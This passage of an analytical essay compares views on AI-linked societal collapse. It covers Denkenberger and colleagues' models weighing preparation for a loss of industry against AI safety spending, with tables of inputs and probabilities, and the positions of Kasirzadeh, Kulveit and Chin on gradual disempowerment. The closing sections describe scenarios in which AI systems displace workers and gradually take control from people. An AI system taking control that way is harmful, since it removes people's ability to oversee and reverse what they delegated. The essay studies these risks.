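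Their case is strongest for local and repeated failures, which people can learn from. It is weaker for a worldwide failure, because ordinary resilience depends heavily on outside help. The speed of AI adoption is also in doubt, since Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky think it is already outpacing safeguards in American infrastructure. The incidents of 2026 are inconclusive, because testing safeguards failed but the damage was limited and the companies involved could respond.

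### Spending on AI safety or on lost industry

Denkenberger and colleagues ask whether another dollar does more good spent on AI safety or on preparing for a loss of electricity and industry. They consider solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions, cyberattacks and pandemics as causes of the outage, but not AI. The preparations include backup radios, instructions for making hand tools and government plans for moving people to food.

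A simplified version of their calculation is

benefit per dollar = p × L × m × T / C

Here p is the yearly chance that the world loses its industry, L is the share of humanity's long-term potential lost if that happens, and m is the share of this loss that preparation would prevent. T is the number of years the preparation stays useful, and C is its cost.

They built two models. The first uses a poll of participants at a 2018 conference for effective altruists, people interested in doing the most good with their money, and estimates that are mostly Denkenberger's. The second uses estimates from another author, Anders Sandberg. The two models' average inputs for a worldwide loss differ widely.

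| Input | Poll and Denkenberger | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance (p) | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost (L) | 16% | 7% |
| Share of loss prevented (m) | 40% | 3% |
| Useful years (T) | 25 | 20 |
| Cost (C) | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying these averages gives a benefit of about 0.5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential in the first model and 0.004 per cent in the second. Per dollar, the benefit is about 200 times as large in the first model as in the second. The full models draw thousands of values from a range for each input and also include losses of a tenth of the world's industry. They compare the result with the value of extra AI safety spending once the world has spent $3 billion on it. The table shows the probability from each model that preparation does more good per dollar than this extra AI safety spending.

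| Spending on preparation | Poll and Denkenberger | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | Over 99% | 99% |
| The whole programme, on average | 95% | 76% |
| The last dollar of the programme | 88% | 50% |

The next dollar spent on preparation does best because the calculation assumes that returns fall as spending grows, and people had spent less than $100,000 directly on this work. The percentages are the chance that preparation beats AI safety spending, not the size of its advantage. In Sandberg's model, preparation probably beats AI safety over the whole programme, but its average benefit per dollar is a fifth as large because a small chance of an enormous benefit raises the average for AI safety.

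Denkenberger and colleagues tested how much the result for the next dollar depends on favourable assumptions. AI safety was the better use of that dollar only when they set seven inputs in the first model, or four in the second, to pessimistic values at once. The case for a small initial investment is therefore fairly strong, if the models' basic structure is right.

The estimate of permanent loss is much less reliable. The poll offered ranges of answers, and half of the respondents chose "10% to 100%", which was entered in the models as 30 per cent. Someone who expected humanity to lose an eighth of its potential therefore counted the same as someone who expected it to lose nearly all. The first model's result was most sensitive to the estimates of how much long-term potential a loss of industry would destroy. Two of the four authors have also published on AI safety, but several work for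 an organization that prepares for such disasters.

The comparison also treats the two causes as separate. If AI could cause a worldwide outage, safer AI would prevent some losses of industry, and the backup radios would help after some AI failures. Each kind of spending would then be worth more than the models' estimates. The figures are too old to use for dividing a budget today, because AI and spending on its safety have both changed a great deal since 2021.

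### Which threshold each position needs

| Position | Needs a broad outage? | What it depends on most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | No | Whether people can undo AI's integration | Little, as they acknowledge |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes, as the trigger in her example | Whether weakened societies can recover | A thought experiment |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Whether people can take back control | Theory and historical comparison |
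| Denkenberger and colleagues | A tenth of industry is enough | How much long-term potential is lost | A poll and the authors' estimates |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They doubt there will be one | Whether ordinary repair keeps working | The history of earlier technologies |

Regulation depends on damage far below collapse, claims of sudden collapse depend on restart capacity, and existential claims depend on irreversibility. Claims of gradual loss depend on whether people can take back what they have delegated to AI. This pattern helps identify what evidence a claim requires, but several cases don't fit it.

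The rules are a partial exception. The EU uses "irreversible" for disruptions that people can eventually repair, and company frameworks often require action based on what a model can do, before it has caused any damage.

Restart capacity alone also can't settle a claim of sudden collapse. The damage must be widespread too, because otherwise undamaged countries could help. In Kasirzadeh's example, distrust and war are larger obstacles than broken equipment. The collapse she describes starts gradually and ends suddenly, and removing AI from the power company after the blackout would not restore power.

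Denkenberger and colleagues treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Their 7 and 16 per cent are average losses, which could combine a small chance of never recovering with a larger chance of recovering to a somewhat worse future. Someone could therefore accept their case for buying radios while thinking that a permanent collapse was very unlikely.

Chin combines two accounts that need different evidence. In his general description of gradual loss of control, small disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's account. But his flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues, and shows AI displacing workers until they can't afford to live. Better black-start generators would help against the critical event but wouldn't help people who have no income.

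A long outage could work against gradual disempowerment. AI systems need electricity, chips and working data centres, so a worldwide grid failure would stop most of them and make human labour valuable again, though this would be a terrible way to regain control. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore requires the infrastructure that AI uses to keep running. Evidence that power grids are robust makes their scenario slightly more plausible, even though it counts against a sudden collapse.
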